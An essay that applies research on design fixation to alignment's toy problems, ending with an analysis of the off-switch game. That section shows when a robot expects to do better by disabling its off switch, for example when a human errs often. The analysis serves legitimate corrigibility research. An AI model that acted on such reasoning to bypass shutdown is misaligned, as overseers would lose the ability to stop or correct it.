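# Design fixation on canonical toy problems in alignment research

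## Design fixation and shared toy problems

Design fixation occurs when a person's search for ideas narrows without their noticing. Someone who has seen one answer to a design problem tends to reuse parts of it, including parts that do not suit the task, and to leave other possibilities unexplored. Researchers have studied the effect in laboratories since 1991, mostly by asking students to design everyday objects.

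Something similar might happen in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. The field has a few canonical toy problems, which are deliberately simplified problems that many researchers learn, cite and build on. In one of them, the off-switch game, a robot decides whether to let a person switch it off. Problems like this may narrow the range of ideas researchers come up with. They may also deepen the work, because people who share a problem can compare their proposals and discover the bad ones early. Which effect is larger is still an open question.

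In *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso (2017) retell two stories that illustrate the concern. Engineers at Sony reportedly assumed that the compact disc would be the size of a long-playing record. Because it stored information far more densely than vinyl, a disc that large would have held so much music that they saw no market for it, and they dropped the project for a time. Engineers at Rolls-Royce reportedly kept the shape of steam turbine blades when they developed gas turbines, and so were slow to adopt materials that would have performed better. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso warn that both stories are only anecdotes. Nobody knows how accurate they are, or whether the engineers involved would accept them.

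### Two definitions

David Jansson and Steven Smith's 1991 experiments gave design fixation its name and the standard method for studying it. They described it as a "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits "the output of conceptual design", the early stage at which a designer settles on a basic idea. They gave students a design brief either alone or with a picture of an existing solution. Most later studies have also used a worked example, which is a problem shown together with a solution.

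Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso define fixation more broadly, as a state in which someone doing a design task makes "a restricted exploration of the design space" (the range of possible designs) because of "an unconscious bias resulting from prior experiences, knowledge or assumptions". This definition covers every stage of design and every kind of prior knowledge, whereas most experiments cover only first ideas and example solutions.

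It also leaves out any mention of harm, because whether a restricted search is bad depends on who is judging and what they care about. A designer who unknowingly repeats an old feature may benefit from years of refinement made for reasons nobody now remembers. In aerospace or pharmaceuticals, a new design can bring new risks and another round of certification. A narrow search can save time, and it can even lead to originality, since a designer who has worked through and discarded the obvious ideas may then reach less obvious ones.

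Evidence that alignment researchers are fixated would therefore not by itself show that the field is worse off. It also follows that a researcher who knows the alternatives and deliberately stays with a familiar problem is not fixated, even if the resulting work is narrow.

### Candles and water jars

The idea has older roots in psychology. Karl Duncker gave people a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall so that it could burn. The preferred solution is to use the box as a platform for the candle. People found it less often, and more slowly, when the box was full of tacks than when the tacks lay beside it. Duncker concluded that the full box had fixed their minds on its usual function. Psychologists still use his term for this effect, functional fixedness.

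Later studies have reproduced the result. *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children* (German and Defeyter, 2000) cites an early replication with adults and reports a new version in which children need a box as a step to help a toy bear reach a high shelf. In a follow-up with 100 children, 89% of the seven-year-olds used the box when it had not served as a container, but only 18% did when it had. About 65% of the five-year-olds used it in either case. German and Defeyter favor the explanation that younger children have a looser idea of what a box is for, which would mean that the older children's more settled knowledge hindered them.

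Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that a method can have the same effect as an object. His volunteers had to measure out quantities of water using jars of fixed sizes. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, give an example with jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once, and then fill the smallest jar twice:

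127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

The same steps solved several more problems. Luchins then gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked them to measure 20. Many used the method they had learned, 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, and missed the much shorter 23 − 3 = 20. When he set a problem that only a two-step method could solve, they gave up and said it was impossible.

Experts are vulnerable too, and can be unaware of it. Bilalić and McLeod tracked the eyes of five expert chess players as they looked for the quickest checkmate on a board that allowed both a famous five-move sequence and a less familiar three-move one. All five insisted that the famous sequence was the fastest. They believed they were searching for something shorter, but they kept looking at the squares relevant to the solution they already had. On a nearly identical board where the famous sequence did not work, they found the three-move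 mate without difficulty.

Failure to see the alternative may not fully explain fixation, however. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy*, a 2022 study of a related task, found that participants could detect the other strategy. It attributes their persistence to how they understood the problem and to an unwillingness to explore. Pointing out an alternative can therefore help researchers who cannot see it, but will achieve little if they have seen it and still do not try it.

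### Limits of the laboratory evidence

Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso, reporting on a 2016 workshop of specialists, call fixation research productive but uncritical and cut off from neighbouring subjects. In a typical experiment, researchers show inexperienced participants an example and then have them sketch ideas for about an hour. The researchers count features that the sketches share with the example as fixation, often without checking whether the participant copied them on purpose. Participants may also guess what the study is about because they were shown an example. The tasks mostly concern first ideas for physical products, and it is uncertain how far the results extend to later stages of work or to tightly constrained problems.

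The evidence is much thinner outside the laboratory. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso concede that "we don't know how to study fixation in the wild", and leave open whether fixation across a community is the same phenomenon as fixation in one person. Any claim that the field of alignment research has become fixated depends on that unanswered question. A research community can work on a problem for years, whereas the students had an hour, and it has critics, rival groups and results that can contradict a favoured idea. But its teachers, reading lists and funders could make a shared bias last longer than any individual's.

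### What a toy problem is for

A toy problem removes most of the detail of a real situation to isolate one mechanism. With one robot, one person and one decision, for example, a researcher can study the effect of a single incentive. The simplification also allows exact definitions, which make proofs possible, and gives rival proposals a common test. Because toy problems require little money or computing power, newcomers can work on them, and researchers can try out immature ideas before committing serious resources.

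Another common defence of toy problems is that they expose bad ideas early. A proposal that fails when most of the difficulties are absent is unlikely to succeed when they return. This is a good rule of thumb, but sometimes the missing detail is what makes a problem manageable. A researcher who leaves it out then has to build an elaborate theory of something that would have followed easily from a fuller version of the problem.

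The main worry is that simplification removes the difficulty that matters. TsviBT, who writes pseudonymously about alignment on the forum LessWrong, explains this using what the mathematician Terence Tao calls an obstruction, which is roughly a reason why a whole class of attempts must fail. For example, dominoes cannot cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. Each domino covers one black square and one white one, but the missing corners had the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Anyone who knows this will stop trying arrangements. TsviBT thinks that alignment researchers have not absorbed this habit, and that many of them work on things "sort-of known to not be able to address the hard problems".

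One obstruction TsviBT has in mind is that a highly capable mind keeps learning, the learning alters it deeply, and few of its properties will last unless something preserves them. TsviBT writes that "the agency you can write down is not the true agency". A toy model that describes an agent by a fixed utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and a fixed rule for choosing actions cannot show this obstruction, because it holds constant the parts that would change.

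Another forum member replied that this argument was too unclear to analyse, especially the steps about deep change, and that such concepts needed to be developed in a grounded way. As this exchange shows, the dispute is hard to settle because critics of toy problems often describe the missing difficulty in words, and the standard way to make such a description precise is to build a simplified model of it. Work on real AI systems does not avoid the problem either, since it tends to assume that future systems will resemble present ones.

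The worry is therefore best assessed separately for each toy problem. The relevant questions are which difficulty the problem leaves out, whether anyone has shown that this difficulty matters, and whether researchers account for it when they draw conclusions about real systems.

### Fixation on a solution and fixation on a frame

Luchins's volunteers were stuck on a solution, but people can also get stuck on a way of seeing the problem. In a well-known puzzle, people must draw four straight lines through nine dots arranged in a square without lifting the pencil. Most people keep their lines inside the square, which the instructions don't require and which makes the puzzle impossible to solve. *Expectation Violation in Political Decision Making*, which traces this line of research back to Duncker, notes that such problems usually require people to restructure the problem's elements or the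 assumptions they have imposed on it.

A problem frame is the set of assumptions that a problem statement makes, before anyone proposes a solution, about who acts, what they can do and what counts as success. Toy problems set a frame on purpose, which is fine. Researchers begin to fixate on the frame when they carry its assumptions over to the real problem without noticing.

With the off-switch game, fixation on a solution would produce many variants of the game's own answer. Fixation on the frame would be harder to spot, because proposals could differ greatly while all keeping one robot, one person and one switch. Their variety, measured as the number of distinct kinds of idea, would still look high. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso raise this possibility for design in general, asking whether visible creativity at one level stops people from recognising fixation at another.

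### Three explanations of a narrow field

If most work in a field clusters around a few problems and answers, fixation is one possible explanation. Researchers may learn the canonical problems early, absorb their assumptions, and then think of few alternatives.

Incentives are another explanation. John Wentworth illustrates it in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 essay, with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. She comes to understand why it is hard, realises that she can't make progress on it, and leaves for work on governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. He ends up with "toy but tangible outputs" and a feeling of progress that Wentworth thinks is mistaken. This explanation doesn't require anyone to overlook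 the hard problem, since Alice leaves it after seeing it clearly. Institutions may find it difficult to correct for these incentives. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that without a mature science of AI, no bureaucracy can easily tell real solutions from fake ones. A funder in that position may well reward whatever produces visible results. Wentworth allows that the easier topics could turn out to be the right ones.

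Finally, the field may be narrow because researchers have tried the alternatives and found that they fail, in which case the narrowness is a sign of progress.

The three explanations make different predictions.

| Observation | Fixation | Incentives | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' awareness of alternatives | They do not think of them, and are surprised to see a good one | They can name them, and say that they cannot afford to pursue them | They can name them, and can show why they fail |
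| Ideas from capable people who have not met the toy problem | More varied, with some good ideas the field had missed | More varied at first, then narrower once these people need results | The same few ideas, or ones that fail for known reasons |
| Incidental features of the toy problem | They recur in later work, even where they do not fit | They recur where they make results easier to obtain | They disappear when they serve no purpose |
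| What widens the field | A restatement of the problem, or different examples | New funding, or better ways to judge slow work | A new proof or experimental result |

Counting papers or citations cannot distinguish between the three explanations, because all three predict that work will cluster. Interviews help only partly, because a fixated researcher might also give confident reasons for rejecting the alternatives. Bilalić and McLeod link Luchins's effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. A researcher's reasons therefore support the evidence explanation only if they persuade people who did not start from the same toy problem. The explanations can also operate together. For example, a problem might become canonical because it yields publishable results, and then shape the thinking of people who never had to choose between it and other problems.

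## Experiments on fixation from worked examples

### Copying a flawed example

Jansson and Smith gave student designers three briefs: a rack for carrying a bicycle on a car, a measuring cup for blind people, and a disposable coffee cup that would not spill. The control group saw no examples, while the fixation group saw examples with deliberate faults, some of which contradicted the brief. A student who copies a good feature may have recognised that it is good, but has no reason to copy one that breaks the brief. Crilly (2019) explains in *Creativity and fixation in the real world* that Jansson and Smith therefore took such copying to be inadvertent and counterproductive.

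According to CMU DRC's *Car-Mounted Bicycle Rack*, a catalogue entry that draws on the 1991 paper, the rack had to be easy to fit, easy to load, harmless to the bicycle and the car, and versatile enough for all bicycles and cars. Jansson and Smith counted the designs and noted how many sat on top of the car, used suction cups or had rails for the tyres. For the coffee cup, they counted designs that would leak and designs with a straw or a mouthpiece. An online outline of the paper, 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), lists these measures and reports 15 students in the control group and 16 in the fixation group for the measuring cup. All 31 were taking a senior course in mechanical engineering design.

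The two groups produced similar numbers of designs, but the fixation group's designs looked more like the example. The students also copied the example's faults, even when the instructions told them to avoid particular features. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, report that the effect appeared in all four design problems Jansson and Smith used. One experiment used 13 professional engineers who volunteered from the structural design department of a large company in Fort Worth, Texas. Jansson and Smith concluded that professionals fixate too, but such a small sample from one department is weak evidence for that.

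Later experiments gave different results about what people take from an example. In *Following the wrong footsteps* (2005), Chrysikou and Weisberg showed pictures of flawed designs to people with no design training, who copied physical details. Purcell and Gero gave some of the 1991 problems to designers, who mostly took over abstract principles. They became fixated only when the example used principles from their own area of expertise. An alignment researcher reading a solved toy problem is more like these designers than like the novices. If the comparison holds, the researcher will keep the principle of the solution but change its surface details, so the borrowing will be hard to spot by comparing papers.

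Perttula and Liikkanen doubt that all of this copying is unconscious. A designer with a complicated brief often solves one part and fills in the rest with standard components, and a component from the example may do as well as any other. They also cite experiments by Landau and colleagues, in which people copied less when they had to keep track of where their ideas came from. They suggest that designers may be able to avoid copying examples unknowingly if the examples stay in view. Deliberate reuse is a less convincing explanation when students copy a feature they were told to leave out.

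### What a familiar answer costs an expert

Chess allows a more exact measurement, because ratings measure each player's strength and there is only one shortest checkmate. *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) used the two boards described in the previous section, one with both the famous mate and the shorter one, and the other with only the shorter one.

They showed 34 strong players the board with both mates and asked for the shortest way to win, with no time limit. Players who missed the short mate then saw the other board, which had only that mate. Twenty-four weaker players saw only this second board.

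| Level (number of players) | Standard deviations above the average rated player | Found the short mate when both were possible | Found the short mate when only it was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster (6) | 5.5 | 100% | Not tested |
| International Master (6) | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Master (11) | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master (11) | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (8) | 2 | Not tested | 63% |
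| Class B (8) | 1 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C (8) | 0 | Not tested | 0% |

To measure the loss, Bilalić and colleagues looked for weaker players who did about as well on a position without the famous mate as stronger players did on a position with it. International Masters scored close to Class A players, Masters close to Class B players, and Candidate Masters the same as Class C players. In each pair, the players' strength differed by three standard deviations, or 600 rating points, a gap that leaves the weaker player almost no chance of winning a game against the stronger one.

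The estimate is rough because the groups were small. The 13% is one player in eight, and two groups that both score zero could still differ a lot in ability. But a second experiment, with other positions and a more natural instruction to find the best move, gave similar differences.

Strong players underestimated the effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to another 12 experts and asked how many players at each level would find the shorter one. The experts guessed 86% of International Masters, 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, but the true figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. One of them said that no Master would miss it. Similar caution may be warranted when experienced researchers believe their own field would have noticed a better approach.

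All the players noticed the famous mate first and then looked for a shorter one. Those who found it took a median of 7 to 10 seconds, depending on their level, and the others searched for about as long before giving up, so lack of effort does not explain the failures. Since the famous mate won the game, they had no sign that they should keep looking.

The grandmasters also saw the famous mate first, but all six then found the better one. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that they knew the rarer pattern well enough for it to come to mind within those few seconds. If so, protection against fixation depends on having already learned the alternative. That helps a great deal in chess, where the best players have studied unusual mates as well as common ones, but it would help less in research on a problem whose better answer nobody has found yet.

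The eye-tracking result in the previous section came from the same team, who describe their method in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010). They identified the squares that matter only for the famous mate and those that matter only for the short one, and measured the share of time that Candidate Masters spent looking at each set at successive stages of the search. On the board with only the short mate, players divided their attention evenly at first, then shifted it to the squares that matter for the short mate shortly before they announced the answer.

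Experts who had already struggled with the first board took 78 seconds to solve the second, which lacked the famous mate, while experts of similar strength who saw only the second board took 37 seconds. This suggests that refuting a favoured solution may not immediately end people's fixation on it.

Fixation does seem to weaken when the familiar solution clearly fails, though. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, confirmed that a familiar solution draws attention away from a better one. But when they made the familiar move a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved elsewhere. Fixation was strongest when the familiar move worked well enough to satisfy the player. A toy problem whose answer is adequate on its own terms could therefore hold a field's attention longer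 than one whose answer visibly fails.

Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly, in *Computer-based 'mental set' tasks*, brought this kind of test closer to engineering. They asked people with engineering qualifications to build the cheapest bridge that could carry a train in an adapted computer game, and analysed the results of 36 of them. In five of the ten rounds, a bridge would hold only if it used every anchor point. In four others, such a bridge would work but cost more than necessary, and in the remaining round it would exceed the budget. Participants who had got into the habit of using every anchor point missed the cheaper designs. They had fixated on an approach they worked out themselves, since nobody had shown them a finished bridge.

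The bridge game has fixed rules and a clear measure of success, so it resembles a formal toy problem more closely than an open brief for a coffee cup does. Researchers do not yet know whether such tasks produce more fixation than open-ended ones. Martin-Raugh, Watts and colleagues (2026) expect stronger effects in closed-ended tasks, but their paper, *Functional Fixedness Constrains Creative Performance*, proposes a meta-analysis and reports no results.

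### Fewer kinds of idea, but better ones

*Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 design studies and found that examples had more mixed effects than the experiments described so far suggest. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to them, and their ideas fell into fewer categories but were more novel on average. Quality rose with the amount of copying. Novelty and quality improved more when people saw fewer and less common examples, and a single uncommon example helped most.

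Jansson and Smith's method could not easily have revealed a benefit of this kind, because they planted faults in their examples, and copying those faults was bound to make a design worse. An ordinary example also contains parts that work, and a designer who copies them benefits from someone else's work. However, the link between copying and quality is only a correlation, and the better designers may also have been better at choosing what to copy.

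Sio and colleagues suggest that a single unusual example stops people from moving between different parts of the problem and leads them to search one remote area in depth. This supports using shared toy problems, since a researcher who spends months on one odd, well-chosen problem may get further than one who samples twenty.

But the studies measured individuals. If every designer in a field starts from the same uncommon example, each may search more deeply while the field examines only one area. Giving designers different examples might keep that depth while covering more areas. An example also stops being uncommon once everyone has learned it, so a toy problem might be most useful to the first researchers who learn it.

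The content of the example also matters. In *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011) distinguish restrictive examples from expansive ones. A restrictive example keeps the object's usual definition and attributes. An expansive example adds an unexpected attribute that changes what the object is. If the brief were for an umbrella, a model with a stronger frame would be restrictive, and one that collected drinking water would be expansive. In two studies, Agogué and colleagues found that people who saw a restrictive example proposed less original solutions than people who saw an expansive one.

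By this standard, a toy problem should do less harm if it leads readers to reconsider what an agent or an instruction is than if it offers a neat solution within the usual definitions. The same problem might have been expansive when it first appeared and restrictive for later readers who learned its definitions as standard.

### Whether examples only use up the obvious ideas

Perttula and Liikkanen offer a different explanation for the loss of variety, which they call the sampling probability effect. People asked for ideas usually begin with the ones that come to mind most easily. If the examples already contain those ideas, and researchers do not count ideas repeated from the examples, then people who have seen the examples have fewer easy ideas left that count, even if their thinking is no narrower than anyone else's.

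Perttula and Liikkanen gave 16 mechanical engineering students 20 minutes to design automatic watering devices for house plants. Half of the students saw four varied examples, including an electronic pump on a timer and a bag of ice that released water as it melted. The students thought aloud as they worked. The researchers divided every design into four functions (where the water comes from, what regulates it, how it reaches the plant and what powers the device) and counted the categories of solution each student used.

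The students who saw examples produced an average of 9.4 ideas covering 12.9 categories, and the control group, which saw none, produced 8.8 ideas covering 13.0. A large difference appeared only when Perttula and Liikkanen excluded the categories that students had already seen in the examples. That left 6.0 for the example group, about half its total, and all 13.0 for the control group. Categories from the examples did not appear significantly more often in the example group's designs than in the control group's.

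The examples also prompted some new ideas. In 13 cases, students mentioned an example just before they came up with a solution that was not in it. These cases made up about 27% of the group's additional solutions.

With eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate amount of copying. Perttula and Liikkanen also told participants not to replicate the examples and showed them four varied designs, whereas Jansson and Smith showed one. The sampling effect convincingly explains why people who see examples produce fewer new categories. It does not explain why they include an example's faults more often than a control group does, because an example that only used up the obvious ideas would not make its own mistakes more common.

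If newcomers to a research field who have read the standard toy problems produce fewer new ideas than newcomers who have not, this alone would not show that the reading had narrowed their thinking. The reading may only have saved them time by telling them which ideas other people had already published. One sign of fixation would be that they reuse the toy problems' arbitrary features more often than newcomers who have not read them.

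Counts of ideas can also mislead because an example may show participants how much detail to provide, as Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2018) suspected in *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*. In one study they reanalysed, 55 first-year engineering students had ten minutes to think of ways to avoid buying a series of larger bicycles as a child grows. About half of them saw an annotated sketch of a modular bicycle. In two of the three studies, as expected, participants without an example recorded more ideas, and more ideas in words alone, while those with an example worked theirs out more fully. Drawing takes time, so participants who saw an example may have recorded fewer ideas because they presented each one more carefully.

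Researchers also can't assume that a control group is free of fixation. Researchers at the University of Michigan, the University of Limerick and Iowa State University studied new engineers who received no example. The engineers tended to keep to their own first idea, according to the University of Michigan's *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas* (2020). Experiments that compare people with and without examples may therefore underestimate fixation. For the same reason, if toy problems were taken off a reading list, researchers might just fixate on their own first ideas instead of a shared example. That could still help the field, because researchers fixated on different ideas would explore more approaches between them.

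### Examples made by AI

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI image generators, which can provide any number of new examples on request, widen a designer's search. They gave 60 people with some experience of visual design 20 minutes to sketch as many characters as they could for a kind and helpful chatbot. All participants first saw the same example, a robot with 14 features that the researchers had listed in advance, such as an antenna, a square face and a gripper. Twenty participants then worked without help, 20 could use Google's image search, and 20 could use the image generator Midjourney.

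The fixation score was the share of the robot's 14 features that reappeared in a sketch. The researchers' statistical model implies scores of about 24% for a typical sketch made without help, 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney. The evidence that Midjourney increased copying was very strong. Participants who used it also tended to produce fewer sketches, with less varied and less original ideas, than those who worked without help.

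Most of this effect may have come from looking at pictures of any kind, since image search increased copying almost as much as Midjourney did. Image search also reduced the number and variety of sketches more than Midjourney did. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of sketches, image search made little difference to variety, and the evidence that Midjourney reduced it was weak.

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues think that some of the fixation began with the prompts. A participant who has just seen a robot and asks the AI for a friendly chatbot is likely to get more images of robots. Other participants moved away from the original example but became attached to the AI's images instead, which the researchers call fixation displacement. Both patterns depend on how people use the tool. Earlier work had suggested that AI could reduce fixation. Davis and colleagues, for example, reported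 that an AI sketching assistant helped designers overcome it.

The experiment used the version of Midjourney that was standard in May 2023, so its figures may not apply to current systems. It also tested image generation, whereas an alignment researcher is more likely to ask a language model for arguments or formal models. Those prompts could also carry over assumptions from an earlier example, but the experiment did not test this.

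### From an hour's task to years of work

An hour-long task covers only the beginning of a search. In many early experiments, participants produced three or four ideas each. Perttula and Liikkanen found in other work that ideas became more novel but came more slowly as a session went on, so some fixation may wear off with time. Crilly pointed out in the University of Cambridge's *Thinking inside the box* that professional projects also have conflicting objectives, long timescales and experienced teams.

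Crilly's 2019 review looked for evidence in published case studies of real design projects. It found many accounts of successful products, including vacuum cleaners, racing cars and folding bicycles, but hardly any recorded when a designer moved from one idea to the next, or what had delayed the move. None was written to study fixation. Crilly also found that experimental papers almost never cite these cases, even when they make claims about real design work.

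The most detailed case is Ron Hickman's invention of the Workmate, a folding workbench. Hickman, who had a background in car design, made his first version from two wooden beams with a traditional vice attached to one of them. While looking for a way to clamp tools between the beams, he suddenly noticed that they resembled the jaws of the vice. If one beam could move, the whole bench top would act as a vice, and leaving out the traditional one would save cost and weight.

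He then abandoned the idea. It broke with convention so completely that he could not accept it himself, and he did not expect others to. His next prototype kept both beams fixed and put a third, movable beam between them. He did not remove the old vice until later, and removing it made a series of other changes possible. Black & Decker went on to sell tens of millions of Workmates.

Under the definition used here, only the first part of this story counts as fixation, before Hickman noticed that the beams could be jaws. Afterwards he knew about the alternative but resisted it. Laboratory studies of first ideas are poorly suited to detecting the delay caused by such resistance, because participants stop long before they have to choose which idea to build. The delay could last much longer in a research field, since researchers may never publish or post a proposal they find ludicrous.

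Another case in the review shows a whole team inheriting an assumption. When the industrial designer Kenneth Grange worked on a new British train, the engineers' design included buffers, the sprung pads that absorb the impact when railway vehicles are pushed together. Grange asked what they were for. The carriages would stay permanently coupled, so they wouldn't need to be pushed around a yard, and the buffers spoiled the aerodynamics. The chief engineer acknowledged that the team had overlooked this. They had always built locomotives and carriages separately, never a complete train of this kind. The buffers came from an older framing of the problem, in which every vehicle had to connect to any other.

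Patent law offers some evidence that entire professions can share such a block. Crilly notes that the European Patent Office lets inventors argue that existing knowledge led skilled people away from the solution, which lawyers call overcoming a technical prejudice. However, applicants have an obvious interest in describing earlier experts as narrow-minded.

The review also gives some support to narrow searches. Successful designers often develop one or a few concepts in depth instead of surveying many. They tend to immerse themselves in a problem for long periods, build and test models, and report persistence more consistently than sudden insight. This fits Sio and colleagues' finding that depth can improve ideas while variety falls. But many of these designers also chose their own problems and were dissatisfied with existing products. James Dyson questions the value of expertise early in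 a project, when it can discourage people from challenging established ideas. The electronics engineer Carver Mead avoided discussing a problem at first because the established language would lead to the same solutions.

Nearly all of these cases are about people who eventually succeeded. A designer who never noticed the better idea has no breakthrough to describe, and neither does one who tried an unconventional idea and found that the conventional one was better. The cases can therefore show how fixation happens and how people escape it, but not how common it is or how often unconventional ideas work better.

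A companion paper with the same main title, *Creativity and fixation in the real world*, uses interviews and prototypes to follow the design of a hand saw, an electrical plug and a bicycle wheel. It concludes that a designer's earlier breakthroughs can cause later creative blocks, which makes those blocks difficult to overcome. Three products are a small basis for a general claim, but an hour-long experiment would probably not have revealed this effect, because its participants have no earlier breakthrough to defend. Researchers who helped to create a field's standard problem, by contrast, may have spent years building on it.

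## The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can stop a person from switching it off, and shows when the robot would have a reason to leave the switch alone. Other researchers have since published versions with different assumptions. Comparing these versions shows which parts of the original problem researchers questioned and which they kept, so the game is a good place to look for design fixation.

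A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Soares and colleagues formalised this as the shutdown problem in 2015 and looked for ways to make an agent indifferent to its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the robot unsure what its human operator wants.

### The moves and the payoffs

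The robot moves first. It can take a proposed action at once, bypassing the human (by disabling the switch, for example). It can also announce the action and wait for a response, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

U is the action's value to the human, which can be positive or negative. The outcome is worth U if the action happens and 0 if the robot ends up off.

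| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot still tries to make the outcome as good as possible for the human.

A rational human allows the action when U is at least zero and stops it otherwise. A robot that waits for such a human therefore gets U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. A robot that decides alone has to make one choice to cover every possibility, so it can expect only the larger of E[U] and 0. The incentive to wait is the difference:

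Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot's incentive to defer to the human is never negative, because the human can choose the better outcome in each case. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost sure that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. However, the incentive shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes more certain.

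### A worked example

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8

Switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a human who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, since the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. The incentive to wait is 6 − 2.8 = 3.2, which is the expected harm the human prevents.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

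6 × (1 − e) − 3.2 × e = 6 − 9.2e

The expected value of waiting falls to 2.8, the same as bypassing the switch, when the human's error rate e is 3.2/9.2, or about 35%. If the human errs more often than that, the robot expects to serve the human better by bypassing the switch. If the human decides by flipping a coin, waiting is worth only 1.4.

If the human approves everything, the robot gets 2.8, the same as if it had acted at once, so mistaken approvals alone never make waiting worse than acting. But too many mistaken refusals can. If the human always stops harmful actions, waiting becomes worse than acting once the human also refuses more than about 53% of the good ones.

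The 35% limit is specific to these numbers. If G, the expected gain from the good outcomes, is larger than L, the expected loss from the bad ones, then waiting is worse than acting when the human's error rate exceeds L/(G + L). A robot that sees little chance of harm will therefore wait only if the human rarely makes mistakes.

### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different model of error, in which people rarely get important decisions wrong but often get trivial ones wrong. The probability π that the human lets the action go ahead is

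π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

When β is close to zero the human almost never errs, and when β is very large the human chooses almost at random. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait becomes

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ is the rate at which the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. The term |μ| Pr(C) is the robot's expected loss if the interruptions were random. The term σ² E[π′] is the value of the information in the human's choice, which increases with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to how good the action is. Waiting is the best move only when the second term is larger than the first.

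The paper illustrates the opposite case with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. In the extreme case, a robot that is certain of U defers only to a human who never errs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot serving customers with different preferences and found that it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty, as a designer might do to guarantee deference, strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

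### The framework behind the game

The game is a simple case of a framework from the same team's paper *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone's behaviour and infers the goals that would explain it. This technique assumes that the person is simply doing the task, but making coffee efficiently, for example, is a poor way to teach someone else to make it.

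The cooperative version is a game for two players, a human and a robot, who share one reward. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, that only the human knows. Each player sees the state of the world and the other's actions, and both know how likely each value of θ was at the start. Because they share the reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, so the designer does not have to reward teaching or learning separately.

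In the paper's example, the human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers a clear preference for paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. A human who is teaching makes one of each, worth 1, to signal that the two are almost equally valuable. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. Teaching therefore loses 0.04 on the human's turn but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

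The off-switch game has the same structure, with U in place of θ. The human can teach the robot only by allowing or stopping the action.

Researchers still work on the general framework, now usually called "assistance games". *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient methods for both players to learn good strategies over repeated interactions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that exact planning is still too slow to use while a robot is working with someone. The paper offers an exact solution for problems where one step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

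### What the game holds fixed

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the game as a simplified model, not a realistic picture. They compared it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players can cooperate or betray each other, and wrote that it was "intended to stand in for a wide variety of more complex scenarios". Those scenarios might involve many people and machines, long interactions, deception or physical force. They expected the main lesson, that agents should be uncertain about the quality of their actions, to apply to those scenarios too.

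The game's problem frame includes at least six assumptions:

- There is one human.
- There is one robot.
- The robot makes one decision.
- The robot already aims at the human's good.
- The human is the robot's only source of further information about the action's value.
- "Off" is a single, harmless state.

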